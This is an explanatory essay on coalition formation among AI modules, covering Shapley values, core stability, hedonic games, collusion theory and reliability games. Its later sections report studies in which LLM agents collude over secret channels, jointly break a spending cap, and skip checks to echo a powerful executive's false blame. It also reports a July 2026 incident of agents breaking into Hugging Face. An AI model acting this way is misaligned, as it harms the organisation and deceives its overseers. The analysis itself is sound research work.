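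Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the Shapley value an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. It depends on what each possible group could achieve, not on how well A forecast on a particular day. It also differs from what the company would lose without A. Switching A off would reduce the weekly savings from 60 to 30, a loss more than twice A's share. Switching off S or R alone would reduce them by 38. The three losses add up to 106, so savings of 60 are too small to credit every module with the full loss its removal would cause.

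Calculating the value requires a figure for every group, including groups that have never operated. Three modules can form seven groups, but ten can form 1,023 and can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. The company would have to estimate most of the figures by simulation, or average over a random sample of orders. A small error in one estimate has a limited effect. If the company overestimates the savings of S and A as a pair by 6, it pays each of them 1 too much and R 2 too little.

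### The core

A division that seems fair may still give some members a reason to leave together. The core is the set of divisions that distribute the full value and give every subgroup at least as much as it could achieve by itself, so that no subgroup would do better by leaving. The company's Shapley values meet both conditions.

| Subgroup | Receives | Could achieve by itself |
|---|---|---|
| S | 23 | 10 |
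| R | 23 | 10 |
| A | 14 | 0 |
| S and R | 46 | 30 |
| S and A | 37 | 22 |
| R and A | 37 | 22 |

The Shapley value lies in the core whenever every member adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The table of joining orders shows that this condition holds here.

The core usually contains many divisions. An equal split of 20 each is in the core, and so is a split that gives S and R 30 each and A nothing. A could receive anything from 0 to 30. The company can therefore use the core to check whether a proposed split gives some subgroup a reason to leave, but the core is little help in settling a dispute over A's fee.

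Sometimes the core is empty. Adding the customer-message module from the previous section would make a group of four worth 59, but S, R and A can achieve 60 without it, so no division of 59 can give those three what they could get alone. The core can also be empty when the full group is best for the company. Suppose any two of S, R and A could save 42, and all three still save 60. Each pair would need at least 42 to stay, so the three pairs' shares would have to add up to at least 126. Each module belongs to two pairs, so those shares add up to only 2 × 60 = 120. Some pair could therefore always do better by leaving, although a split into a pair and a lone module would save the company at most 52. Independent firms might never settle, but a single owner can forbid the pair to leave.

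The Shapley value can also fall outside the core even when the core isn't empty. Suppose S saves an extra 12 with a forecast, and either of two identical forecasting modules can supply it. The Shapley value gives S 8 and each forecaster 2. But S and either forecaster could keep all 12 between them, so the only division in the core gives everything to S. A company deciding whether to renew its contract for the second forecaster should consider what it would lose by cancelling, which is nothing, rather than the module's Shapley value.

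### Groupings that no single member wants to leave

Modules may also leave one at a time. A partition of the modules into groups is Nash-stable if no single module would do better by moving to another group or working alone. To check this, the company needs to know what each module would receive in every group it could join. Game theorists call the situation a hedonic game when each module's outcome depends only on which modules are in its group.

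If the company splits each group's savings equally, the full coalition is Nash-stable. Each module receives 20, whereas S and R would each receive 10 alone and A would receive 0. No other grouping is stable. For example, if S and R form a pair and A works alone, A can raise its share from 0 to 20 by joining them.

An equal split can also prevent a useful coalition. Suppose a navigation module, N, saves 2 alone, S saves 10 alone, and the two together save 14. An equal split gives each 7, so N gains by joining S, but S then gains by leaving. No grouping is Nash-stable, even though the company saves 2 more when they cooperate. The Shapley value makes the coalition stable by giving S 11 and N 3, which is more than either saves alone.

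Under Nash stability, a member can join a group without the group's permission. Individual stability is a weaker requirement that permits a move only if nobody in the receiving group becomes worse off. Under the equal split, S could refuse N, and the two would remain apart in an individually stable grouping that leaves the company 2 worse off. In *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, Caskurlu and Eser study games in which all members of a group receive the same payoff. They prove that these games always have a grouping that satisfies a strong form of individual stability, and that a program can find one in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

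Guaranteeing Nash stability requires stronger assumptions. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) shows that a Nash-stable partition always exists if each pair of members has a fixed value that is the same for both, and a member's payoff is the sum of these values within its group. When a member gains by moving to another group, the total of the pair values inside groups rises by the same amount. There are only finitely many groupings, so these moves must eventually stop. The delivery company doesn't quite fit the condition, because 6 of its 40 in synergy arises only when all three modules work together.

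### The search for a good grouping

The number of possible groupings grows so quickly that Sandholm and colleagues considered comparing them all practical only for fewer than about 15 agents. Fifteen agents can be grouped in about 1.4 billion ways. They also report that finding the best grouping is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of agents grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

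Before 1999, game theorists usually studied cases where there was no need to search for the best grouping, because the standard models assumed that merging two groups never lowers their combined value. At worst, the merged group could keep following the two groups' old plans. Sandholm and colleagues object that coordination takes effort and that a larger joint problem takes longer to solve, so time may run out before the group finds a good plan. The best grouping may then lie anywhere between one large group and complete separation.

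They also prove that no method can guarantee any fraction of the best possible value with fewer checks than the search described earlier needs. Checking one more grouping, in which every module works alone, doubles the guarantee. With ten modules, this 513th check raises it from a tenth to a fifth. With 20 modules, the search needs 524,288 checks before it can guarantee anything. That is about a hundred-millionth of all groupings, but each check requires estimates of what the groups would achieve.

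Finding a stable grouping, like finding the most valuable one, is difficult. Deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete for arbitrary preferences. Even the games that Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved stable can be hard to solve. *Computing Stable Outcomes in Symmetric Additively Separable Hedonic Games* examines this problem under several definitions of stability. The sequence of improving moves must end, but it may be extremely long.

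All these methods assume that a group's value does not depend on what outsiders do. Sandholm and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails when groups share resources. If S and R form a group that uses most of the vans in the morning, a separate group for grocery deliveries will achieve less. The grocery group's value then depends on how the other modules are grouped, so a single figure in a value table cannot represent it. For a company whose modules share vans and a budget, this may be a more serious obstacle than the number of possible groupings.

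### An experiment with six language-model agents

Language-model agents may also give different answers when asked twice whether they want to change groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether such agents settle into stable groups. The experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with estimated scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each episode, the agents received a question and could change groups one at a time for up to 30 rounds.

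The 2,400 episodes were split equally among six conditions. Two conditions assigned agents by simple rules, one random and one greedy, and the other four used different prompts. Under plain prompting, 41.8% of episodes ended in a grouping that the study classed as Nash-stable. A general instruction to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a structured prompt raised it to 73.2%. The structured prompt asked each agent to compare the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance, consider coordination costs and then choose. Guo and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on agents giving consistent answers than on their choosing the best group.

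Their own payoff formula is hard to reconcile with these results. For a group of k agents, the value is

v = (the group's best score in each skill, averaged over the skills) − 0.15 × k^1.3,

and the members share it equally. The paper's worked example has three agents with different strengths. The first two together are worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each, and all three are worth only 0.07. Guo and colleagues use the comparison to show that a larger group can cost more than it adds. But the same formula gives the three agents about 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 when they work alone, so none of them should join anybody.

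The paper applies its formula to lone agents too, and one of its appendices gives a lone agent with a perfect score a value of 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The six agents in the experiment have even less reason to cooperate than the three in the example. Their published scores give each agent a value of between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in any pair, and even less in a larger group. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore the one in which all six work alone.

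The choice should also have been easy. Guo and colleagues estimate that the agents choose reliably when two options differ by more than 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model, and working alone beats joining the best available pair by at least 0.33 for every agent. Yet the average group under the structured prompt had 2.1 members. The greedy rule, under which each agent joins whichever group gives it the highest payoff, should always have ended with six separate agents and a stability rate of 100%, but the reported rate is 52.1%. The paper presents as a success an episode in which the first agent joins two others because their skills complement its own, although according to the formula this cuts its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

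The way the study measured stability probably explains this. At the end of each episode, the researchers asked the agents whether they wanted to move, and classed the grouping as stable if none did. The prompt in the appendix shows each agent the members' skills but doesn't give the formula or the size of the coordination cost. The agents had to guess the coordination cost of a larger group, and their guesses were apparently much lower than the formula's values. On this reading, the 73.2% is the share of episodes that ended with no agent wanting to move. It doesn't show that the groups were stable under the stated payoffs.

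That also weakens the claim about consistency. If stability is tested by asking agents about their preferences again, agents that repeat their answers will tend to pass whether or not the answers are good. Across the five conditions with preference data, consistency and choice quality have a correlation above 0.99, so the paper's data can't show which one accounts for the differences in stability. The theoretical support is modest too. One theorem guarantees a stable partition only if agents can distinguish payoffs that differ by about 0.04, a much smaller difference than the tested models could distinguish. Another gives a minimum stability rate of about 35%. The observed rate was 73.2%, so far above that minimum that it hardly tests the theory.

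The structured prompt may still be useful. It raised the repeatability of answers from 0.64 to 0.86 and the groups' accuracy from 72% to 81%. Accuracy was calculated from the answers, not from the payoff formula. However, the paper gives no accuracy figure for the six agents working alone, so the benefit of grouping them is unknown. Stability under the structured prompt also fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

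Guo and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and they expect newer ones to be more consistent. They also assume that agents report their preferences truthfully, but in practice an agent that overstates its skills may attract work it does badly.

### Agents that bargain over their shares

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets agents negotiate payments instead of assigning shares centrally. Before acting, each agent states what it intends to do and judges whether this will help or harm the others. It can then ask for payment if its action helps them, or offer compensation if it harms them. After the task, each agent estimates what it contributed, and the group negotiates the final shares. Agents use fixed message formats to announce an action, propose a payment with a reason, and accept, reject or counter a proposal.

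In the simplest test, one agent must pull a lever, which costs it 1, so that the other can open a door and gain 10. Neither can gain anything alone. The Shapley value divides the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent that opens the door should pay the other 5.5, leaving each with 4.5. Without negotiation, the agents consistently failed to cooperate, and ordinary negotiation succeeded only occasionally. With only the first stage of the method, they cooperated but often split the gain unevenly. With the full method, each received close to 4.5.

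A second game is closer to the problem of a module whose work appears in another module's figures. Four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing a companion or drawing the monster's attacks earns only 0.5, but the team can't win without enough of this support. Hua and colleagues ran the game at three levels of difficulty and listed three sets of results for each. The damage figures add up to enough to defeat the monster in eight of the nine sets with the full method, and in none with ordinary negotiation. With the full method, the heroes also took turns drawing attacks, which they had mostly avoided under ordinary negotiation.

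The final shares were within 2.9 percentage points of the shares Hua and colleagues calculated as fair. When the agents used only the first stage, the largest error was 6.3 points, for the hero who most often drew the monster's attacks. In a separate trial at the hardest level, the shares moved closer to the calculated ones as the number of negotiation rounds rose from one to three.

Results were less even in ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as programmer and chief technology officer. Hua and colleagues compared each agent's share of the reward with a range based on the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes that its role produced. For a simple body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, although the chief technology officer's range ended at 11.7% and the programmer's began at 30.9%. Most other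 shares fell within their ranges or close to them. The ranges are a rough standard of fairness because they depend on how much weight each kind of work receives. The comparison also covered only two software projects.

Despite its name, the method does not necessarily calculate Shapley values. The paper's formula takes the loss from removing an agent from the full group and averages that same figure over every possible group, so the result is just the removal loss. For the delivery company, it would give S and R 38 each and A 30, a total of 106 when only 60 is available, so the agents would have to bargain their claims down. Scaling the claims in proportion would give S and R about 21.5 each and A 17, compared with Shapley values of 23, 23 and 14. In the two-agent game the difference disappears, because both agents make the same claim and an equal split is correct.

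Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the payments can't adjust while a task is under way, which would matter if a van broke down halfway through a shift. The heroes avoided support work because the rules rewarded attacking four times as much, and none of the conditions changed those rules. A company that owns all its modules could raise the reward for support without any negotiation, and this simpler alternative also deserves a test.

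## When does a gain for the coalition become a loss for the organisation?

The value v of a coalition measures only what its members achieve. A coalition can therefore have a high value and still cost the organisation money, if departments or customers outside it bear the expense. Economists have studied this problem in human organisations since the 1980s, as collusion and internal lobbying. Recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that similar losses can occur even without collusion.

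### Losses outside the coalition

Suppose S and R adopt a joint plan that gives parcel routes priority for drivers and vans until noon. The plan improves both modules' scores, but the grocery department's morning orders leave late. Some food spoils, some customers cancel, and customer service pays refunds. The table shows the effects in thousands of dollars a week.

| Module or department | Change |
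|---|---|
| S (less overtime) | +10 |
| R (less van mileage) | +10 |
| Grocery department | −18 |
| Customer service | −12 |
| Whole company | −10 |

If C is the coalition and uⱼ is the result of department j outside it, the change for the organisation is

ΔW = Δv(C) + Σ Δuⱼ = 20 − 30 = −10.

None of the tests in the previous section would reveal the loss. The Shapley value gives S and R 10 each, that division is in the core, and neither module would do better by leaving. Those tests check whether the members benefit from staying together, which they can do by passing costs to others. Replacing the separate targets for overtime and mileage with one target for total cost would help only if the total included spoiled food and refunds.

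A coalition can be worth keeping even if it harms other departments. If the plan cost them $5,000 instead of $30,000, the company would be $15,000 better off and could compensate them. The net effect matters, but it can be hard to calculate. The savings appear at once in two figures that managers already follow, whereas the losses are spread across several departments and may take months to appear if customers leave gradually. The company could charge the coalition for the harm, turning its $20,000 gain into a $10,000 loss, but it would first have to estimate the $30,000 in harm.

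### Collusion in a hierarchy

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper for Tirole's 1986 article, presents the classic theory of collusion inside firms. Its model has three levels: a worker, a supervisor who observes something about the worker's effort, and an owner who relies on the supervisor's report.

If the owner can see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, honest reports are easy to obtain. The owner pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and bases the worker's pay on the report. Hidden payments undermine this arrangement. In Tirole's example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults, while the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived. Suppose a bad report would cut the worker's pay by $100. If the worker secretly pays the engineer $40 for a clean report, the worker gains $60 and the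 engineer gains $40 compared with an honest report. The owner then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to employ the engineer. The result is less extreme if the owner can also observe an outcome related to quality, such as customer returns, and link the engineer's pay to it.

Tirole points out that most hidden transfers are favours, because cash is too easy to detect. A foreman who covers for the workers gets a calm workshop in return. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it usually depends on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly. Long relationships have benefits, but they also make these bargains easier to sustain. Tirole uses this to explain why large organisations move managers between posts, hire outside consultants and run on impersonal rules that leave supervisors little discretion. The evidence is mostly examples, such as a sociologist's finding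 that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to monitor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from a later agreement to misreport what the supervisor found. An agreement not to monitor leaves no false report to discover, because the supervisor never learns the truth.

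### Lobbying for internal resources

People can also distort an organisation's decisions without a secret bargain. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term "influence costs" for the losses that arise when members try to sway decisions for private benefit. These include the effort members spend, the bad decisions that follow if they succeed, and whatever the organisation loses by trying to control them. Laux gives lobbying for larger capital budgets as an example.

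Suppose the parcel and grocery departments both want the same ten new vans, which would be about equally useful in either. Each spends $4,000 of staff time making its case, so the company loses $8,000 whichever department wins. A fixed rule that gives each department five vans would avoid that expense. Even if the equal split were worth $3,000 less than the best allocation, the company would be $5,000 better off with the rule.

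*Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (Milgrom, 1987) similarly concludes that an efficient organisation limits the discretion of decision makers, especially where a decision matters a great deal to the members it affects but little to the organisation as a whole. *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell) finds that rigid practices that otherwise seem inefficient can be the best response to lobbying. But a rigid rule also keeps the organisation from acting on useful information. If grocery demand doubles, the department cannot get a sixth van.

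### Which assumptions apply to software

Both theories assume that someone inside the organisation has information the decision maker lacks, and modules often hold such information. R has a record of every van request it refused, while a manager may see only the weekly mileage. A module's local target can take the place of private benefit. S's optimiser or training favours plans that reduce overtime, whatever happens to the grocery department.

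Modules have no wages, no fear of losing income and no other job offers, all of which affect people's behaviour in Tirole's model. They can't take cash bribes either, but most of the transfers Tirole describes are favours, and modules can exchange whatever they control. For example, R could grant S's van requests with few checks while S rosters drivers wherever R has spare vans, and each would raise the other's score. If the modules learn from rewards or keep notes, this pattern could persist without any message proposing it.

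The owner is in a much stronger position than an employer of people because it can record every message, clear a module's memory and run the module again on the same inputs. This brings it closer to the case in which Tirole's owner sees every transfer. However, a favour can look like an ordinary decision even when the owner sees it. In Tirole's example, a defence contractor hires an official it has dealt with and can always attribute the choice to the official's talent. Likewise, R might have approved S's request because it was a good one.

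Some remedies used with people may also work less well with AI modules. Moving a supervisor to another workshop interrupts old relationships, but if the company replaces a checking agent with another copy of the same model, the new copy will have the same tendencies. Lobbying also takes less time when a language model can write a hundred budget requests in the time a manager takes to write one. This could increase the number of requests, and the decision maker still has to assess them all.

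### Broken rules without a compromised module

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied losses that require neither an attack nor a secret bargain. The researchers, from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, define an interaction risk as the possibility that an interaction will contribute to a material violation of an organisational rule. To count a failure, they must identify the point where roles or stages of work meet, such as an approval or a handoff, and show how it introduced, worsened, authorised or preserved the violation. They must also show that the rule no longer holds at the end point under examination, and cite the recorded steps that support the finding.

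They write the rule as a function φ(τ, K), where τ is the record of a run and K contains the relevant policies, permissions and facts. The function equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that exceeds its own spending limit has broken a rule, but this is not an interaction failure because no other role contributed.

The study simulated five office workflows and ran each with ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It included 1,158 runs, 1,020 in the main experiments and 138 in supplementary tests. No outsider altered the agents or inserted instructions into their inputs, although one simulated customer hid earlier payments and one simulated colleague made a false claim. Three workflows concern spending, review and the assignment of work. The other two, on delegation and handoffs, also produced failures.

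#### Payments that were each permitted

In the spending workflow, one customer contacted five service agents during one quarter. Each agent could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy limited the total to $40 per customer per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each within the $20 limit together exceeded $40. In one run, three payments had already brought the total to $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid another $15.

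Most of the agents could see the payments but did not know about the cap. The total exceeded $40, for whatever reason, in 48 runs. In about 69% of these, the agent that pushed the total over $40 already had the earlier total in its context. It had searched the policy in 12.5% of the 48 runs and acknowledged the cap in one.

The workflow made overspending likely. The cap appeared only in an employee handbook, and no software enforced it. Checking the payment record took six simulated minutes, while agents had six to ten minutes to resolve a case. Customer satisfaction, a target for two of the five agents, rose automatically when an agent paid enough. The 78% failure rate shows that individual permissions and a written policy may not protect a shared limit, but given this workflow, it is not an estimate of how often real companies break their limits.

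Stronger pressure to meet targets raised the number of failures from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30. Five models broke the cap in all six of their runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two of six.

These service agents did not coordinate for a joint gain, so they were not a coalition in the usual sense. But the outcome looks much like that of S and R, because the payments improved the agents' own figures and the company bore the cost.

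#### A false claim from a powerful executive

The review workflow began with an outage in a payments system. The company's own engineers had caused it by cutting database connections from 200 to 20, but a colleague blamed an outside vendor. A reviewing agent could examine up to two records before publishing its report. The researchers kept the false conclusion the same and changed who made it.

The vendor was blamed in 2 of 120 public reports when the claim came from an intern, and in 24 of 120 when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor when the claim came from the vice-president, so those 24 reports came from at most six models.

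The reviewers rarely concealed what they believed, with only 3 of the 480 published reports contradicting the reviewer's private assessment. The difference lay mainly in whether they investigated. Of the 438 reviewers that opened a relevant record, 2 blamed the vendor, compared with 37 of the 42 that opened none. Those that opened none resemble the supervisor in Bac and Kucuksenel's model who stops monitoring, but they received no side payment. Because the reviewers chose whether to investigate, comparing the two groups can't establish how much the missing evidence contributed to the error.

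Reviewers in the simulation also had a reason to avoid checking, because opening a restricted record took 20 minutes and, under the powerful vice-president, carried a career penalty. A smaller test of 48 runs varied job title and power separately. Power raised the rate of incorrect public reports by 25 percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The title alone did not raise the rate. Reviews under the vice-president took 35.9 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 minutes under the other three colleagues, so a manager watching only speed would have thought the harmful condition was the best one.

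#### Reviews sent to the wrong agent

In the third workflow, an orchestrator chose an agent to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. The candidates were a legal agent, a commercial agent and a generalist, and each reported its own ability and expected speed. Only the legal agent could read the company policy needed to recognise an unacceptable clause about where the vendor could store data.

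The orchestrator sent 149 of 240 reviews to one of the two agents other than the legal agent. The generalist received 57% of the reviews and caught the clause in 35% of those, whereas the legal agent caught it in 84%. The orchestrator's instructions stressed a 12-hour deadline, a previous missed deadline and a specialist budget that was 85% spent. The legal agent was at a disadvantage under this deadline because it had given a realistic estimate of several days. When the researchers relaxed the deadline, misrouting fell from 23 of 30 runs to 6 of 30.

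A wrong assignment did not always lead to a bad decision. Only 6 of the 240 runs failed at every stage and ended in approval, because the summary often still included a warning or the approving agent stopped the contract. The company still paid for reviews by agents that lacked the necessary policy.

### Reciprocal approval and lasting capture of resources

Ma and colleagues list thirteen risks but did not test eight of them in these experiments. The untested risks include the two closest to a harmful coalition, "reciprocal approval collusion" and "persistent resource capture".

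Reciprocal approval occurs when two agents repeatedly treat each other's requests more favourably than comparable requests from others, without being told to collude. For example, a procurement agent and a budget agent might approve each other's requests quickly while giving other departments full checks. If an agent is equally careless with everyone, the problem is poor control rather than reciprocal approval. Suppose agent R approves 95% of agent S's requests after one check, but approves 70% of similar grocery requests after four. The gap would justify an investigation, but proving an exchange of favours would also require examining how S treats R's requests.

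Resource capture occurs when the same agents keep a disproportionate share of something scarce, such as computing time, legal reviews or budget priority, over repeated rounds while other valid requests wait. High use that matches recorded need does not count. This condition matters for R because a parcel department with three-quarters of the orders may properly receive three-quarters of the vans.

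Both definitions closely match the older theories. One covers favours between a checker and the party it checks, and the other covers success in competing for resources. Ma and colleagues provide ways to recognise both behaviours, but no evidence of how often they occur.

### Experiments on collusion in cooperative teams

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested collusion more directly in *Colosseum*. Their agents had to cooperate on hospital patient transfers, software tickets or meeting schedules. The agents exchanged messages and then chose actions, and a formula gave each combination of actions a joint reward. In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel as well as the public one and compared the results with runs that had only the public channel. They tested 19 models.

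They measured harm as regret, the amount by which a result falls short of what was possible. If F is the team's joint reward, x* is the best set of actions and x is what the agents did, the team's regret is

F(x*) − F(x).

Each agent also has its own regret, which is the highest reward it could have earned, given what the others did, minus the reward it received. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. If outsiders fall short by 4 on average and members by 1, the advantage is 3. A positive advantage means that members came closer, on average, to their best possible reward than outsiders did, but not necessarily that the team did worse.

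The same framework allows for agents that give some weight to the common goal and some to their coalition. Such an agent maximises

(1 − λ)F + λG,

where G is the coalition's goal and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on it. In the parcel example, the joint plan changes the company's result by −10 and the coalition's by +20. An agent with these objectives would choose the plan if −10(1 − λ) + 20λ is positive, which requires λ to exceed one-third. A module need not disregard the company entirely to join a harmful coalition.

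#### Collusion without instructions

When the researchers added the secret channel but gave no instruction to collude, the coalition's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues call this "unprompted collusion", but the count is weak evidence for it. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time.

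Some of the increase may also come from ordinary cooperation. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent suggests to another that they choose different tasks to cover more ground, which a manager might welcome. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel. They also found that the unprompted groups harmed the team's overall result less than groups told to maximise their own joint reward.

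#### Plans that agents did not carry out

With those instructions, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time on the same assumption. A separate language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and this score also rose by at least one point in 15 models. But models with more collusive messages did not tend to have a larger advantage. The correlation was −0.14, too small to distinguish from zero with 19 models.

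Agents often wrote plans to collude but did not carry them out. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" and suggest several possible reasons, including poor coordination and a lack of actions that would have achieved the plan. A company needs to examine both messages and actions. If it reads only messages, it may raise alarms about plans that agents never carry out, and it may miss a coalition whose messages look innocent but whose actions favour its members.

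#### Control over shared resources

In the hospital test, some coalitions contained only hospital departments, and others included R, the agent that supplied shared resources. Coalitions with R deserve particular attention because they usually gained an advantage without a measurable loss to the team. When they pursued their own reward, their regret was low, between 0.02 and 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 the worst. The whole team's regret was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as without collusion.

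The damage was greater when the researchers instructed the coalition to lower the team's result even if the coalition also did worse. With the supplier in the coalition, the team's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of departments alone usually did less damage because they controlled fewer actions. S or R would be unlikely to attempt such sabotage without an attacker, but the finding indicates how much the team's result depends on the module that allocates resources.

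Persuasion often helped coalitions in the software-ticket test. The most reliable tactic was to present a poor choice as good for the other agent. Claims of authority and offers to trade favours sometimes backfired, because the colluding agents all chose the task that was best for them and got in one another's way. In the worst cases, their regret rose to more than 2.6 times its level without persuasion.

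These tests involved a single round of decisions, mostly among copies of one model, and the researchers knew in advance which agents belonged to the coalition. They can't show whether two modules would build up an exchange of favours over months, the process that matters most in Tirole's theory.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Agents have also coordinated without anyone planning it outside deliberate tests of collusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a report for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk (2026) examined how the agents reasoned and worked together. Nakamura and colleagues cite the report to support their claim that agents coordinating through message boards may collude to pursue an unintended objective.

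Office modules do different work and would usually harm different people. A scheduling module isn't assigned to break into computers, and a plan like that of S and R would mainly harm the company's own departments, not another firm. But engineers connect office modules on purpose, so S and R would already have a way to coordinate.

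## How much can one faulty or compromised module cost the group?

The harm a faulty or compromised module does depends on how it goes wrong. It may stop, it may make unintended errors, or an outsider may steer it while the other modules still rely on its output. If the analytics module (A) stops, S and R can go back to planning without a forecast. If A sends a false forecast, S and R will roster drivers and move vans to match it, and the company may be worse off than if it had never connected the three.

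### Expected value for the delivery company

In the value table, S, R and A together save $60,000 a week, and S and R save $30,000 without A. If A stops for a week, the company therefore loses $30,000, provided that S and R detect the failure at once and can still plan without the forecast. The loss will be higher if engineers have removed the monthly averages that S previously used.

Suppose A keeps running, but a software fault scrambles its forecast. R sends some vans to the wrong depots and others to the right ones by luck, and the three modules save only $10,000. The result is worse if an outsider has altered A's data so that the forecast is always too low for the busiest districts. Parcels pile up there every day, the company pays for overtime, refunds and emergency van hire, and the three modules lose the company $40,000. These figures, like the rest of the value table, are invented.

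If p is the chance that A is in a bad state in a given week, and b is the coalition's value in such a week, the expected value in thousands of dollars is

60(1 − p) + bp.

S and R do better without A when this is less than 30, which happens when p exceeds 30/(60 − b).

| State of A in a bad week | Value in that week | Expected value at a 10% chance | Chance above which S and R do better without A |
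|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 30 | 57 | None |
| Making random errors | 10 | 55 | 60% |
| Compromised | −40 | 50 | 30% |

A module can do more harm when compromised than good when it works properly. A adds 30 in a sound week, but a compromised week leaves the company 70 worse off than having no forecast, so it takes more than two sound weeks to make up the loss. A's Shapley value of 14 doesn't reflect this loss, because it depends only on what each group achieves when its members work properly. The damage depends on how much the other modules rely on A. If S and R used the forecast only to choose between equally good plans, it would make little difference whether the forecast was true or false.

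Random errors tend to do less damage than deliberate ones because they partly cancel out. Suppose A forecasts 20 districts and each figure is wrong by 10 parcels. If each figure is equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical error in the total is 10 × √20, or about 45 parcels. An attacker who shifts every figure by 10 parcels in the same direction produces an error of 200. The attacker could also raise ten figures and lower the other ten by the same amount, which would leave the total correct and pass any check of the total alone.

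An attacker can also choose which week to compromise A. If the compromise comes just before Christmas and costs $100,000 instead of $40,000, a 10% chance of compromise gives an expected value of $44,000. S and R do better without A once that chance exceeds about 19%.

The chance that A is compromised depends on how quickly the company notices a compromise. Suppose A works properly for an average of 50 weeks before a compromise begins, and the compromise lasts d weeks. A is then compromised for a fraction d/(50 + d) of the time, which is 10% when d is about 5.5 and 30% when d is about 21.

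### Coalitions whose members may drop out

Game theorists have studied the mildest of these failures, in which a member drops out and the rest carry on. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2012), in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*, gave each member i a probability rᵢ of surviving and assumed that members fail independently. The value of a coalition C then becomes an average over all the groups of survivors it might be left with:

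vʳ(C) = Σ P(C′) × v(C′),

where C′ is a group of survivors and P(C′) is the probability that exactly those members survive. To find P(C′), multiply rᵢ for every survivor by 1 − rⱼ for every member that fails. They call the new game the reliability extension of the original.

If only A can fail and it has a 90% chance of surviving, the formula gives 57 again. If each of the three modules has an independent 10% chance of stopping, the coalition is worth 49.9, about as much as when A alone has a 10% chance of being compromised. If all three instead depend on one cloud service that goes down in 10% of weeks, the expected value is 54. Complementary modules lose less on average when they fail in the same week, although the company saves nothing that week.

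Unreliability also lowers a member's fair share. Bachrach and colleagues' formula for the Shapley value multiplies each member's share by its own probability of surviving. If S and R never fail, A's share drops from 14 to 12.6.

As the joining orders showed, the delivery company's modules add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones, which makes the game convex. Bachrach and colleagues prove that a convex game keeps a non-empty core when members may drop out, whatever their chances of doing so. In *Agent Failures in Totally Balanced Games and Convex Games*, Bachrach, Kash and Shah prove the stronger result that the game with possible dropouts is itself convex and remains so if members become even less reliable. The company can therefore always divide the expected savings so that no subgroup has a reason to leave.

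The risk of failure can make an unstable coalition stable. In an earlier example, any two of S, R and A could save 42 and all three could save 60, so some pair could always do better by leaving. Suppose each module now has a 10% chance of stopping. Expected savings are then 54.1 for all three together and 35.8, 34.9 and 34.9 for the pairs. Each module belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares of the group's savings add up to 108.3, which is more than the 105.7 needed to keep every pair from leaving. The core is therefore no longer empty, meaning that the savings can be divided so that no pair would do better by leaving. This happens because the group of three still has a working pair if one module stops, while a pair that leaves loses that backup.

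Bachrach and colleagues found the same effect in a small communication network. In *Reliability Weighted Voting Games*, Bachrach and Shah found that stability in simulated voting games rises on average as failures become more likely. Bachrach, Kash and Shah describe an exception, a voting game with five members, three of them unreliable, in which the core disappears when one member's survival probability falls from 50% to 10%. A coalition can also become stable while losing value, as in the earlier example, where expected savings fell from 60 to 54.1 as the coalition became stable.

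None of these results applies to a compromised module. In the reliability extension, a failed member contributes nothing, so the worst outcome is what the remaining members produce without it. Adding A to S and R raises the expected value by r × 30, where r is A's probability of surviving, so the change is never negative. Even a forecaster that fails nine weeks in ten would add 3 a week on average, before any cost of connecting it.

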